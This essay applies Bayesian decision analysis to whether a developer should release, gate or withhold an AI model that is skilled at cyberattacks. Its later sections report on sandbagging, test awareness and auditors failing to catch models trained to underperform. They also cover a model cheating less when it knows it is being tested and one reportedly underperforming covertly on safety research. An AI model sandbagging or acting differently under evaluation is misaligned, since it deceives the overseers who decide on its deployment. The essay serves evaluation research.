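Suppose a developer runs a new model ten times on a simulated company network, and the model takes over the whole network twice. Axios reported the same score for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. The developer can release the model to everyone, give gated access to vetted organizations only, or withhold it.

Broad release, gated access and withholding are all realistic options for a model that is good at hacking. In June 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos over safety concerns and two weeks later let the company supply it to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

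### Three invented utilities

Let p be the model's true success rate on the test. The utilities below are invented for illustration, in billions of dollars a year.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 10 | 100p² | 10 − 100p² |
| Gated access | 4 | 10p² | 4 − 10p² |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harm depends on p² because a higher success rate, p, makes each attack more likely to work and probably also encourages more people to try. If the number of attempts is proportional to p, the number of successful attacks is proportional to p². Anterola and colleagues expect a similar effect from models that can run whole attacks alone, since the number of attacks may then depend on the AI's ability instead of the number of criminals.

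The *harm coefficient*, 100, is the yearly harm that broad release would cause if the model always succeeded. Gated access keeps 40% of the benefit and lets through 10% of the harm, a share called the *leakage*.

### Two methods, two answers

With a uniform prior, 2 successes in 10 runs give the posterior distribution Beta(3, 9). Its mean is 3/12, or 0.25. The utilities depend on p², and the average of p² under a Beta(α, β) distribution is

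E[p²] = α(α + 1) / ((α + β)(α + β + 1))

which here is 12/156, or 0.0769. The expected utilities are therefore

broad release: 10 − 100 × 0.0769 = 2.31

gated access: 4 − 10 × 0.0769 = 3.23

and the developer should choose gated access.

A developer who plugged in the mean of 0.25 would square it to get 0.0625. Broad release would then score 3.75 and gated access 3.38, so the developer would release the model to everyone. Plugging in the observed score of 0.2 instead widens the gap to 6.00 against 3.60. With either estimate, the developer chooses broad release, which is worse than gated access by $0.92 billion a year on average.

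### The same calculation by simulation

Simulation leads to the same choice without the formula. Each of the ten representative draws of p below is roughly the middle of a slice that contains a tenth of the posterior probability.

| p | Broad release | Gated access | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 9.36 | 3.94 | Broad |
| 0.12 | 8.56 | 3.86 | Broad |
| 0.16 | 7.44 | 3.74 | Broad |
| 0.19 | 6.39 | 3.64 | Broad |
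| 0.22 | 5.16 | 3.52 | Broad |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.38 | Broad |
| 0.28 | 2.16 | 3.22 | Gated |
| 0.32 | −0.24 | 2.98 | Gated |
| 0.37 | −3.69 | 2.63 | Gated |
| 0.48 | −13.04 | 1.70 | Gated |
| Mean | 2.59 | 3.26 | Gated |

Broad release is better in six of the ten draws, but gated access has the higher average. Broad release is ahead by a total of 18.6 in those six draws and behind by a total of 25.3 in the other four. Without the last draw, broad release would have the higher average, at 4.32 compared with 3.43 for gated access.

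Under the full posterior, broad release has a 57% probability of being the better option and a 27% probability of doing more harm than good. A developer who chooses gated access will therefore probably turn out to have been too cautious. The choice is still right, because releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than restricting a safe one. In its 2026 manual, NICE, which judges whether new treatments are a good use of money for Britain's National Health Service, similarly requires both the expected result for each treatment and the probability that the treatment is worth its cost.

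The averages in the table are slightly too high because ten draws represent the upper end of the distribution poorly. The top slice includes values well above 0.48, where the harm is greatest. Ten random draws would be worse, since they would favor broad release about a third of the time. With 4,000 draws, the standard error of the difference between the two options falls to about 0.10, which is small compared with the true difference of 0.92. NICE's manual recommends checking how much the results vary as the number of simulations grows.

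### Why uncertainty raises expected harm

Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.35. The mean is 0.25, and at that value broad release does $6.25 billion of harm. The harm is $6 billion higher if p is 0.35 but only $4 billion lower if p is 0.15. The average harm is therefore $7.25 billion, which is $1 billion more than at the mean. A function that rises faster and faster like this is *convex*.

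For p², the effect of uncertainty has an exact size:

E[p²] = (mean of p)² + variance of p

The figure 0.0769 is 0.0625 plus a variance of 0.0144. The variance adds $1.44 billion of expected harm under broad release but only $0.14 billion under gated access, which is why it changes which option ranks higher.

If harm were linear in p, only the mean would matter, as in Amazon's launch rule. Suppose broad release did 25p of harm and gated access did 2.5p. At the mean of 0.25, they would score 3.75 and 3.38, the same as with the plug-in estimate, and averaging over the posterior would change neither score. Broad release would then be the right choice after 2 successes in 10. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about ecological decisions. NICE's committees prefer estimates that average over the uncertainty unless the model is linear.

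Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from public access at roughly $50 billion plus $30 billion times p, where p is the score on The Last Ones. Because this formula is linear in p, using a single value for p causes little error. Their total for GPT-5.5, based on the observed 2 in 10, is $55.9 billion, while the posterior mean of 0.25 would give $57.4 billion. But if the volume of attacks grows with ability, as they suggest it may, the formula becomes convex, and a single value would understate the harm.

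Economists have studied this problem for decades. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one point, and its best estimate is that each unit of tightening lowers it by half a point, with a standard error of half a point. A plug-in rule divides 1 by 0.5 and tightens by two units. If the bank's loss is the square of the amount by which it misses its target, and it had no strong prior belief about the effect, the best amount is

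effect / (effect² + variance) = 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 unit

Tightening by two units has the same expected loss as doing nothing, while tightening by one unit halves that loss. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) recommends this kind of cautious rule. It proves that the expected loss from the plug-in rule can be infinite, because a very small estimated effect leads to a huge policy change.

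Allowing for uncertainty doesn't always favor caution. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) describes a decision about whether to treat a group of male youths, based on three studies. The plug-in decision was to withhold treatment, but the optimal decision was to treat. In a simplified version, the payoff depended on the larger of two noisy estimates. The larger of two noisy numbers is, on average, higher than the larger of their averages, so uncertainty raised the expected benefit of acting.

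The same could happen with AI if harm leveled off as p rose. For example, criminals might be able to break into more companies than they could extort. Uncertainty about p would then lower expected harm, and a plug-in estimate would be too cautious. A developer therefore needs evidence about the shape of the harm curve as well as its height, which the ten test runs don't provide because they measure only p.

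### Deriving the score threshold

Broad release is better than gated access when

10 − 100E[p²] > 4 − 10E[p²]

which means that E[p²] is below 6/90, or 0.0667. Withholding is better than gated access when E[p²] is above 4/10. After k successes in 10 runs with a uniform prior, E[p²] is (k + 1)(k + 2)/156, so each possible score leads to one action:

| Successes in 10 | E[p²] | Broad release | Gated access | Best option |
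|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 8.72 | 3.87 | Broad |
| 1 | 0.038 | 6.15 | 3.62 | Broad |
| 2 | 0.077 | 2.31 | 3.23 | Gated |
| 3 | 0.128 | −2.82 | 2.72 | Gated |
| 6 | 0.359 | −25.90 | 0.41 | Gated |
| 7 | 0.462 | −36.15 | −0.62 | Withhold |

Before running any tests, the developer can write down a plan to release broadly at 0 or 1 successes, give gated access at 2 to 6, and withhold at 7 or more. As with the b/(b + L) rule, only the relative size of the harms and benefits matters.

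Plugging in the posterior mean gives the same action as averaging utility at every score except 2. Under a uniform prior, all eleven scores are equally likely before the test, so the plug-in method costs $0.92 billion one time in eleven, or about $84 million a year on average. The choice of method matters when the score falls close to a threshold.

Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to GPT-5.5's results by adding safeguards and starting a trusted-access program. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which scored 3 in 10 and later 6 in 10. The invented utilities would put all three scores in the gated range, but this isn't evidence for those utilities, because it is easy to choose numbers that give this result.

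A score threshold also applies only to the test it was set for. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model solved the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. With the same utilities, that score would make gated access worth −$4.7 billion, so the developer should withhold the model. But Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones, so a given success rate on it indicates greater ability. The developer would need a new harm curve for it, probably with a larger coefficient. For public access, the curve would also have to account for the safeguards that AISI switched off during the tests.

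### Why more runs permit a higher score

With more runs, the developer can release the model broadly at a higher measured score:

| Runs | Broad release | Gated access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 1 (10%) | 2 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 20 | Up to 4 (20%) | 5 to 12 | 13 or more |
| 100 | Up to 24 (24%) | 25 to 63 | 64 or more |
| 1,000 | Up to 257 (25.7%) | 258 to 632 | 633 or more |
| p known exactly | Below 25.8% | 25.8% to 63.2% | Above 63.2% |

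One reason is that a smaller variance leaves room for a higher mean, since E[p²] is the squared mean plus the variance and has to stay below 0.0667. The posterior mean can be at most about 0.230 after 10 runs, 0.255 after 100 runs, and 0.258 if p is known exactly.

The uniform prior lowers the threshold more than the variance does. It pulls every estimate towards 50%, so a score of 20% in 10 runs becomes a mean of 25%. If fractional successes were possible, the threshold after 10 runs would be a score of 17.6%, which is 8.2 percentage points below the threshold for a known p. The variance accounts for 2.8 of those points and the prior for the other 5.4.

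A more optimistic prior can reverse the pattern. Suppose the developer expects a success rate of 10% and gives that belief the same weight as ten runs. Gated access then starts at 4 successes in 10 runs, but at 28 in 100. More evidence lowers the acceptable score because the data gradually outweigh the reassuring prior. A developer who claims that a longer test justifies accepting a higher score should therefore show that this holds under the prior it used.

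### Changing one input at a time

All the thresholds so far depend on invented numbers, so the next step is to vary them. The harm coefficient ranges from 20 to 200, the same tenfold range as the estimate of worldwide cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use. Leakage ranges from zero to 30%, which is deliberately pessimistic, since their exposure factors for vetted users are at most 9%.

Gated access does leak in practice. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a group of unauthorized users got into Mythos Preview in April, partly because one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. They guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. According to the report, they used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. This case shows that leakage is above zero, but not how large it is.

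Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. The harm from gated access is always the harm from broad release multiplied by the leakage share, so a higher harm coefficient raises both harms.

| Input changed | Gated access starts, 10 runs | Gated access starts, 100 runs | Withholding starts, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25 | 7 |
| Harm coefficient 20 | 6 | 58 | Never |
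| Harm coefficient 200 | 1 | 18 | 5 |
| Prior mean 10%, weight of 2 runs | 3 | 26 | 8 |
| Prior mean 10%, weight of 10 runs | 4 | 28 | Never |
| Prior mean 50%, weight of 10 runs | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| No leakage | 2 | 24 | Never |
| Leakage 30% | 3 | 29 | 4 |

The harm coefficient has the largest effect on the threshold for gated access, moving it from 1 success to 6. The prior moves it from 0 to 4, but only if the developer gives the prior as much weight as the whole test. Leakage barely changes it. After 100 runs, the prior has little effect, moving the threshold only from 24 to 28 successes. The harm coefficient still moves it from 18 to 58, because more runs don't measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

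Leakage matters more for the choice between gated access and withholding. With 30% leakage, gated access is best only at exactly 3 successes. Above 40% leakage, it is never best. Gated access keeps 40% of the benefit, so if it lets through more than 40% of the harm, its ratio of benefit to harm is worse than broad release's. Broad release is then the better option whenever gated access is better than withholding.

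NICE's manual also recommends reporting *switching values*, the values at which the decision changes, for influential inputs that are highly uncertain. The analyst should report how far each one is from the best estimate. For a score of 2 in 10, the developer should switch to broad release if the harm coefficient is below 87 instead of 100, or if leakage is above 22% instead of 10%. With a prior worth two runs, the developer should switch if the prior's mean is below 38% instead of 50%. This decision is fragile because nobody could estimate the harm coefficient to within 13%.

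A wrong choice can cost little even when the decision is fragile, because two options are worth nearly the same amount close to a switching value. Large errors cost more, and the amount depends on the direction of the error. If the coefficient is really 20, choosing gated access after 2 successes loses $4.6 billion a year compared with broad release. If it is really 200, choosing broad release loses $7.8 billion compared with gated access.

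A developer who is unsure whether the harm coefficient is 20 or 200 can use its average, provided the coefficient is independent of p, because utility is linear in the coefficient. If 20 and 200 are equally likely, the average is 110, and gated access has the higher expected utility, 3.15 to 1.54.

Changing one input at a time can miss what happens when several are wrong together. After 2 successes in 10, a harm coefficient of 200 alone still leads to gated access, and leakage of 30% alone leads to broad release. If both are true, gated access is worth −$0.6 billion and broad release −$5.4 billion, so the developer should withhold the model. NICE's manual warns that one-at-a-time analyses become increasingly unhelpful as the number of uncertain inputs grows, and it recommends using simulation to vary all of those inputs at once.

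### Adding a fourth option

The list of options is an input too. In June 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public with some safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. Suppose safety filters would keep $9 billion of the $10 billion benefit and let through 55% of the harm. The benefit is invented, and 55% is within the range that Anterola and colleagues assume for filtered public access. The utility is then

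9 − 55p²

After 2 successes in 10, this option scores 4.77, compared with 3.23 for gated access. It is the best choice at 1 or 2 successes, and gated access is best at 3 to 6. At 2 successes, adding filters to the list of options gains $1.5 billion a year, more than the $0.92 billion gained by averaging instead of using a plug-in estimate. With filters available, a plug-in estimate of 0.25 leads to the same choice as the full posterior.

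## When tests understate what a model can do

In the worked example, the developer releases a model to everyone after 0 or 1 successes in 10 runs, treating a low score as a sign of low ability. But a capable model can also score low because its testers used poor prompts, weak tools or too little computing power. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how well the model performed under those conditions and how well it can perform under better ones. A capable model can also score low by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on the test than it could.

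*Test awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model needs this ability to sandbag only during tests, but the ability doesn't lower a score by itself, since a model that recognizes a test may still do its best.

### Ability that testers fail to draw out

A low token limit is one cause of the gap, as the FrontierMath scores showed. On two sets of software tasks, where the usual limits are already in the millions, McFadyen and colleagues found that higher limits added less than 2 percentage points. But on 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

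Better software around the model can matter even more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an older case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in one test. With better tools it exploited 71%, and with several attempts it exploited all of them. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success proves a model has an ability, while a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

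METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, treats its figures as lower bounds for this reason, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software for two of the models it tested and less on the others, so its figures probably understate some models more than others. Academic research lags further behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026) distinguishes a model's elicitation gap from the gap in published papers, which may also reflect slow publication and limited access to models. Across 4,766 papers, the median gap was 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That figure describes the literature, so a developer can't use it to correct one model's score.

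A developer can still include the elicitation gap in the calculation. In the worked example, broad release is the best option while E[p²] is below 0.0667. If better elicitation would multiply p by f, it would multiply E[p²] by f². After 1 success in 10 trials, E[p²] is 0.038, so gated access becomes the better choice once f exceeds 1.32. After 0 successes in 10, f must exceed 2.3 for gated access to be better.

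A single best guess for f can mislead, just as one for p can. Suppose f is equally likely to be 1 or 1.6. Squaring its average, 1.3, gives 1.69, which favors broad release after 1 success. Averaging f² instead gives 1.78, which favors gated access.

### A model in which tests give only a lower bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens if tests keep falling short as AI improves. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. The true level, yₜ, is hidden and rises over time. Tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there, so the evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. A function r(u) gives the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

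P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y to yₜ. The estimate stays that low only if the tests miss everything in between. If sensitivity is a constant k, the average underestimate approaches 1/k.

In the simulations, evaluators want to know when danger passes level 5. With k at 2, they find out half a level late on average. With k at 0.5, they are about 1.5 levels late when they detect it, and there is an 8% chance they still haven't detected it at level 10.

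Sensitivity may also drop at higher levels, for instance because evaluators can't afford to build harder tests. If it falls to 0.1 above level 6, the average underestimate grows from 0.5 at level 6 to about 3.6 at level 10, even with the better tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether also rises, to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold lies well above level 6, that chance is over 80% with either set.

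Moving all the good tests above level 6 would give evaluators almost no warning as danger approached the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of danger and harder tests.

Their numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that inferring r from real evaluations is difficult. They expect sandbagging to reduce sensitivity at high levels of danger. In the extreme case, a model hides its ability on every test and r is zero everywhere. The estimate is then certain to be 0, however dangerous the model is and however many such tests the evaluators run.

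### Auditors against sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could catch a model of this kind. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests by imitating a weaker model. The other three performed at their full ability, although two of those had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

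A second team had to find the sandbaggers. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and considered the other sandbagger fit to deploy. In this tiny sample, the models it suspected were, if anything, more likely to be honest. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

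The exercise shows that sandbagging can defeat capable auditors. It doesn't show how often models sandbag without being trained to, because the first team trained these models to do it. There is less evidence about that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses a report that OpenAI's model does worse work on safety research. If the report is right, a commercial model is covertly underperforming, though on research tasks and not in a test of dangerous ability.

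### Recognizing a test and acting on it

There is much more evidence that models recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on the same measure for all six models studied.

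Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as models get better at recognizing tests. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test when asked, and the evidence on whether models act on that recognition is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on it are separate abilities.

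The newest models may be different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behavior.

In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, measured cheating rather than hidden ability, but it suggests that a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

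### Adding concealment to the worked example

None of these studies gives the probability that a particular model is hiding its ability in a particular test. Suppose the developer puts it at 5%, which is an invented figure. Suppose also that a concealing model always scores 0, and that before the test every success rate p is equally likely, whether or not the model conceals. An honest model then scores 0 in 10 with probability 1/11. After ten failures, the chance of concealment is

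0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/11) = 36.7%

The score gives no information about what a concealing model can do, so E[p²] for such a model stays at its prior value of 1/3. For an honest model it is 0.013. The average is

0.367 × 0.333 + 0.633 × 0.013 = 0.130

which is nearly twice the limit for broad release. The expected utility of broad release falls from 8.72 to −3.03, and gated access, at 2.70, becomes the best option. A prior chance of concealment of about 1.8% is enough to change the decision.

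If concealing models always score 0, a single success proves that the model is honest, and broad release is the best option again. The developer would then choose gated access at 0 successes, broad release at 1 and gated access again at 2, so no single score cutoff works. This rule relies far too heavily on one success, because a concealing model may not always score 0. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, and a weaker model sometimes succeeds.

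### Why more clean results can raise suspicion

If the developer keeps running the same test and the model keeps failing, the chance of concealment rises to 84% after 100 runs and approaches 100% with more. No number of failures would justify broad release, because E[p²] never falls below 0.107. Expected harm falls until E[p²] reaches that minimum after four or five runs, and then rises with each further failure.

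*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyzes the same effect in other settings, including a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test read "British" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Five "British" results in a row make a British origin about 95% likely, but twenty in a row make it only about 62% likely, because such a long streak is more likely to come from the additive. Similarly, if 1% of police line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain.

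In the AI example, the effect comes from the uniform prior, which treats honest models that can't do the task at all as practically nonexistent. Under that prior, an honest model has only a 1-in-101 chance of failing 100 times in a row, while a concealing model is certain to. Suppose instead that half of honest models are truly incapable, with p equal to 0, and the other half have the uniform prior. The chance of concealment after ten failures is then

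0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2 + 1/22)) = 8.8%

and broad release is the best option again, at 6.97 to 3.70. The prior chance of concealment would have to be nearly 12%, instead of 1.8%, to change the decision.

| Failures in a row | Chance of concealment, uniform prior | Best option | Chance of concealment, half of honest models incapable | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Gated | 5% | Gated |
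| 5 | 24% | Gated | 8.3% | Broad |
| 10 | 36.7% | Gated | 8.8% | Broad |
| 100 | 84% | Gated | 9.4% | Broad |
| Endless | 100% | Gated | 9.5% | Broad |

The choice between these priors should depend on how comparable models perform. A small, old model probably can't take over a simulated company network, so the developer should expect ten failures. Ten failures from a model that beats Mythos Preview at every other hacking task would be much more suspicious. This reasoning can go wrong. One of the honest models in the auditing exercise was a small model that its makers had padded to look larger, so the auditors expected more of it and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

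Under either prior, repeating the test can't distinguish an incapable model from a concealing one, because both fail every time. In the second version of the example, an honest, incapable model remains 9.5 times as likely as a concealing one no matter how many times the test is run.

### Evidence that could settle it

A test result lowers the chance of concealment only if an honest model is more likely to produce it than a concealing one. With the uniform prior, the chance of concealment has to fall from 36.7% to below 16.8% before broad release is the best option again. That requires a result at least 2.9 times as likely from an honest model as from a concealing one.

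To learn how a model behaves when it conceals its abilities, developers can test it on something they already know it can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses harmless questions in two versions, one plain and one with a note presenting it as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation. The plain version shows what the model can do, so a lower score on the other is a sign of concealment. The researchers gave their model a reason to underperform, so the study tests the method but doesn't measure how often models conceal their abilities.

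Such trials could provide measured likelihoods to replace the assumption that a concealing model always scores 0. Suppose they showed that scores drop for 80% of concealing models and, by chance, for 10% of honest ones. If the developer's model shows no drop, as would 20% of concealing models and 90% of honest ones, the chance of concealment falls from 36.7% to 11.4%, and broad release is the best option. If the score does drop, the chance rises to 82%. The comparison fails if a model can tell that the note is fictional, or if it hides only abilities that are actually dangerous.

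A related approach is to test whether a model is capable of concealment. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails its tests of those two skills very likely couldn't scheme successfully. That result would lower the prior probability of concealment. If it fell from 5% to 1%, the chance of concealment after ten failures would be 10%, low enough for broad release. But a model might also hide these skills, and newer models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes this reassurance harder to get.

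Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model is hiding. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. If training always works, a concealing model behaves like an honest one afterward, so its chance of failing ten more times is 1/11 instead of 1. After ten more failures, the chance that the model was concealing its ability falls to 9.1%. Even if it was, the second test has measured that ability. E[p²] drops to about 0.005, and broad release scores 9.52 to 3.95.

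Broad release is the best option only if training exposes at least 77% of models that conceal their capabilities. In the exercise, training exposed both models tested. With a uniform prior, that gives an average estimate of 75%, just below the threshold. Those two models may also have been unusually easy to expose, because the first team had trained them to sandbag in a simple way.

Training can also teach an honest model something new. One honest model in the exercise improved by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. Such an improvement is weak evidence of sandbagging, but it still matters if the developer plans to release the weights, since users could train the model the same way. Barnett and Thiergart point to a harder limit, which is that nobody can write a correct demonstration of an attack that no human has thought of.

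A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues' probes gave strong and consistent signals on one sandbagger but were no use on the other. They also raised false alarms on an honest model that used too many double negatives. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 70% of concealing models and 30% of honest ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance of concealment falls from 36.7% to 19.9%, and the developer should still choose gated access. If the probe missed only 20% of concealing models, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance would fall to 14.2%, which is low enough for broad release.

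A developer could combine the evidence from a probe that flags nothing and an unchanged score on the labeled questions, but multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that the checks fail independently. If the same models tend to pass both checks while concealing capabilities, the second check adds much less evidence than its likelihood ratio alone would imply.

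## How much more testing is worth its cost

After 2 successes in 10 runs, the developer in the worked example should choose gated access, even though broad release has a 57% chance of being the better option. Further runs might show which option is better. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before acting rather than acting now. It is measured on the same utility scale as a release, so the developer can weigh it against the money and time the test would take.

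In the radon analysis, testing the house in Maryland lowered the expected loss from $1,840 to $1,700, before counting the price of the test. The test was therefore worth $140, and it cost $50.

### The value of knowing p exactly

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who popularized this kind of analysis in the 1960s, valued both complete and partial information. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning the unknown quantity exactly:

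EVPI = E[max U(d, p)] − max E[U(d, p)]

Here "max" means the highest value among the available actions d. In the first term, the developer learns p and then picks the best action for it. In the second, the developer doesn't know p and has to pick the same action whatever p is.

In the ten representative draws used earlier, a developer acting now chooses gated access every time. A developer who knew p would switch to broad release in the six draws where it is better and keep gated access in the other four. The gains from switching total $18.6 billion a year, an average of $1.86 billion over the ten draws. The full posterior gives an average of about $1.85 billion a year, which is the value of knowing p exactly and therefore the most that any test of p can be worth.

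An analyst can also calculate the value of learning one input while the others stay uncertain. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses this calculation to decide what to study next. If the harm coefficient is equally likely to be 20 or 200, learning its true value would be worth $2.31 billion a year, and learning p would be worth $1.70 billion. So a good study of how much damage attacks do could be worth more than any number of extra runs.

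### Ten more runs

Real tests leave some uncertainty. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the gain from a particular test with result x:

EVSI = E[max E[U(d, p) | x]] − max E[U(d, p)]

The inner average uses the posterior after the result, and the outer one covers all the results the test might give. The developer has to make this calculation before seeing any of them, so it works with imagined results. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, set out a simulation for medical prediction models that carries over directly:

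1. Draw a value of p from the current posterior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate ten runs with that success rate.
3. Update the posterior with the simulated result.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility under the updated posterior.
5. Record the utility of that action at the value of p from step 1.

After many rounds, the analyst averages the recorded utilities and subtracts the value of acting now, which is 3.23 in the example. Ten runs have only eleven possible results, so here the answer can also come from a short table:

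| Further successes in 10 | Probability | Broad release | Gated access | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 7.63 | 3.76 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 6.05 | 3.60 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 4.07 | 3.41 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 0.450 | Below gated access | Best option | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the products shows that ten more runs are worth about $1.13 billion a year. All of that value comes from the three results that would switch the choice to broad release.

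| Further runs | Switch to broad release at | Chance of switching | Value, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 successes | 75% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 63% | 0.77 |
| 10 | Up to 2 | 55% | 1.13 |
| 20 | Up to 4 | 48% | 1.37 |
| 100 | Up to 25 | 56% | 1.72 |
| p known exactly | p below 25.8% | 57% | 1.85 |

The first ten runs add far more than the next ninety. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found the same pattern for a model that predicts deaths after a heart attack. Adding data on 1,000 patients to an initial 500 would let American doctors correctly identify the equivalent of 806 more high-risk patients a year. Perfect information would raise that only to 1,004, and data beyond 4,000 patients added little.

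On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues used sets of five runs. Five more runs would be worth $0.77 billion a year to this developer. The computing would cost almost nothing by comparison, judging by the estimate of $50 per run on Zero Energy. The utilities are invented, but ten more runs would be worth $113,000 a year even if the stakes were 10,000 times smaller. These values hold only if the model performs as well as it can, because a model that hides its ability could produce the reassuring results on purpose.

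Simulation error matters more when a test is worth little more than it costs. In *Should I pay for more information?*, Bland (2026) simulated gamblers who can buy extra coin flips before betting on the next flip. The estimated value of the extra flips was too noisy with 2,000 iterations, so Bland raised the number to 10,000. For some gamblers, buying and not buying were still so close in value that Bland would have run the program for much longer.

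### A test that cannot change the action

According to a basic theorem in the slides *Sequential Decisions*, waiting for free evidence is strictly better than acting now if the evidence might change the decision. But if the developer would take the same action after every possible result, the two terms of the EVSI formula are equal and the test has no decision value, however accurate it is.

Bland's gambler is offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. The gambler has seen the coin land once on each side and can pay $1 to see more flips before deciding. A gambler who cares only about average winnings should pay if the dollar buys about ten flips or more. The most cautious gamblers should never pay, because they would still refuse the bet after seeing the flips.

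The same rule applies to companies that test AI products. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that if a firm can't repair an agent in response to an evaluation's findings, the evaluation has zero value before subtracting its cost and negative value afterward. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) recommends against a pilot project whose expected value of sample information (EVSI) is below its cost, unless the company can name another reason for it. If a developer has already fixed its launch date and access rules, a last round of tests can't improve those decisions, although the results may still help outside researchers or guide work on the next model.

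Applying the rule one run at a time can end testing too early, because one more run may be worth nothing even when two more are worth something. Suppose the model had succeeded in 6 of its first 10 runs. Gated access would then be the best option, and it would remain the best whether an eleventh run succeeded or failed, so that run alone would be worth exactly zero. Two more runs would be worth about $0.10 billion a year, because two successes would lead the developer to withhold the model.

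### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI has published a program, optstop, that uses a different stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced it in August. The program tracks the *credible interval*, the range that contains the true success rate with a given posterior probability (97% by default), and stops testing when that interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single question and to groups of questions. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

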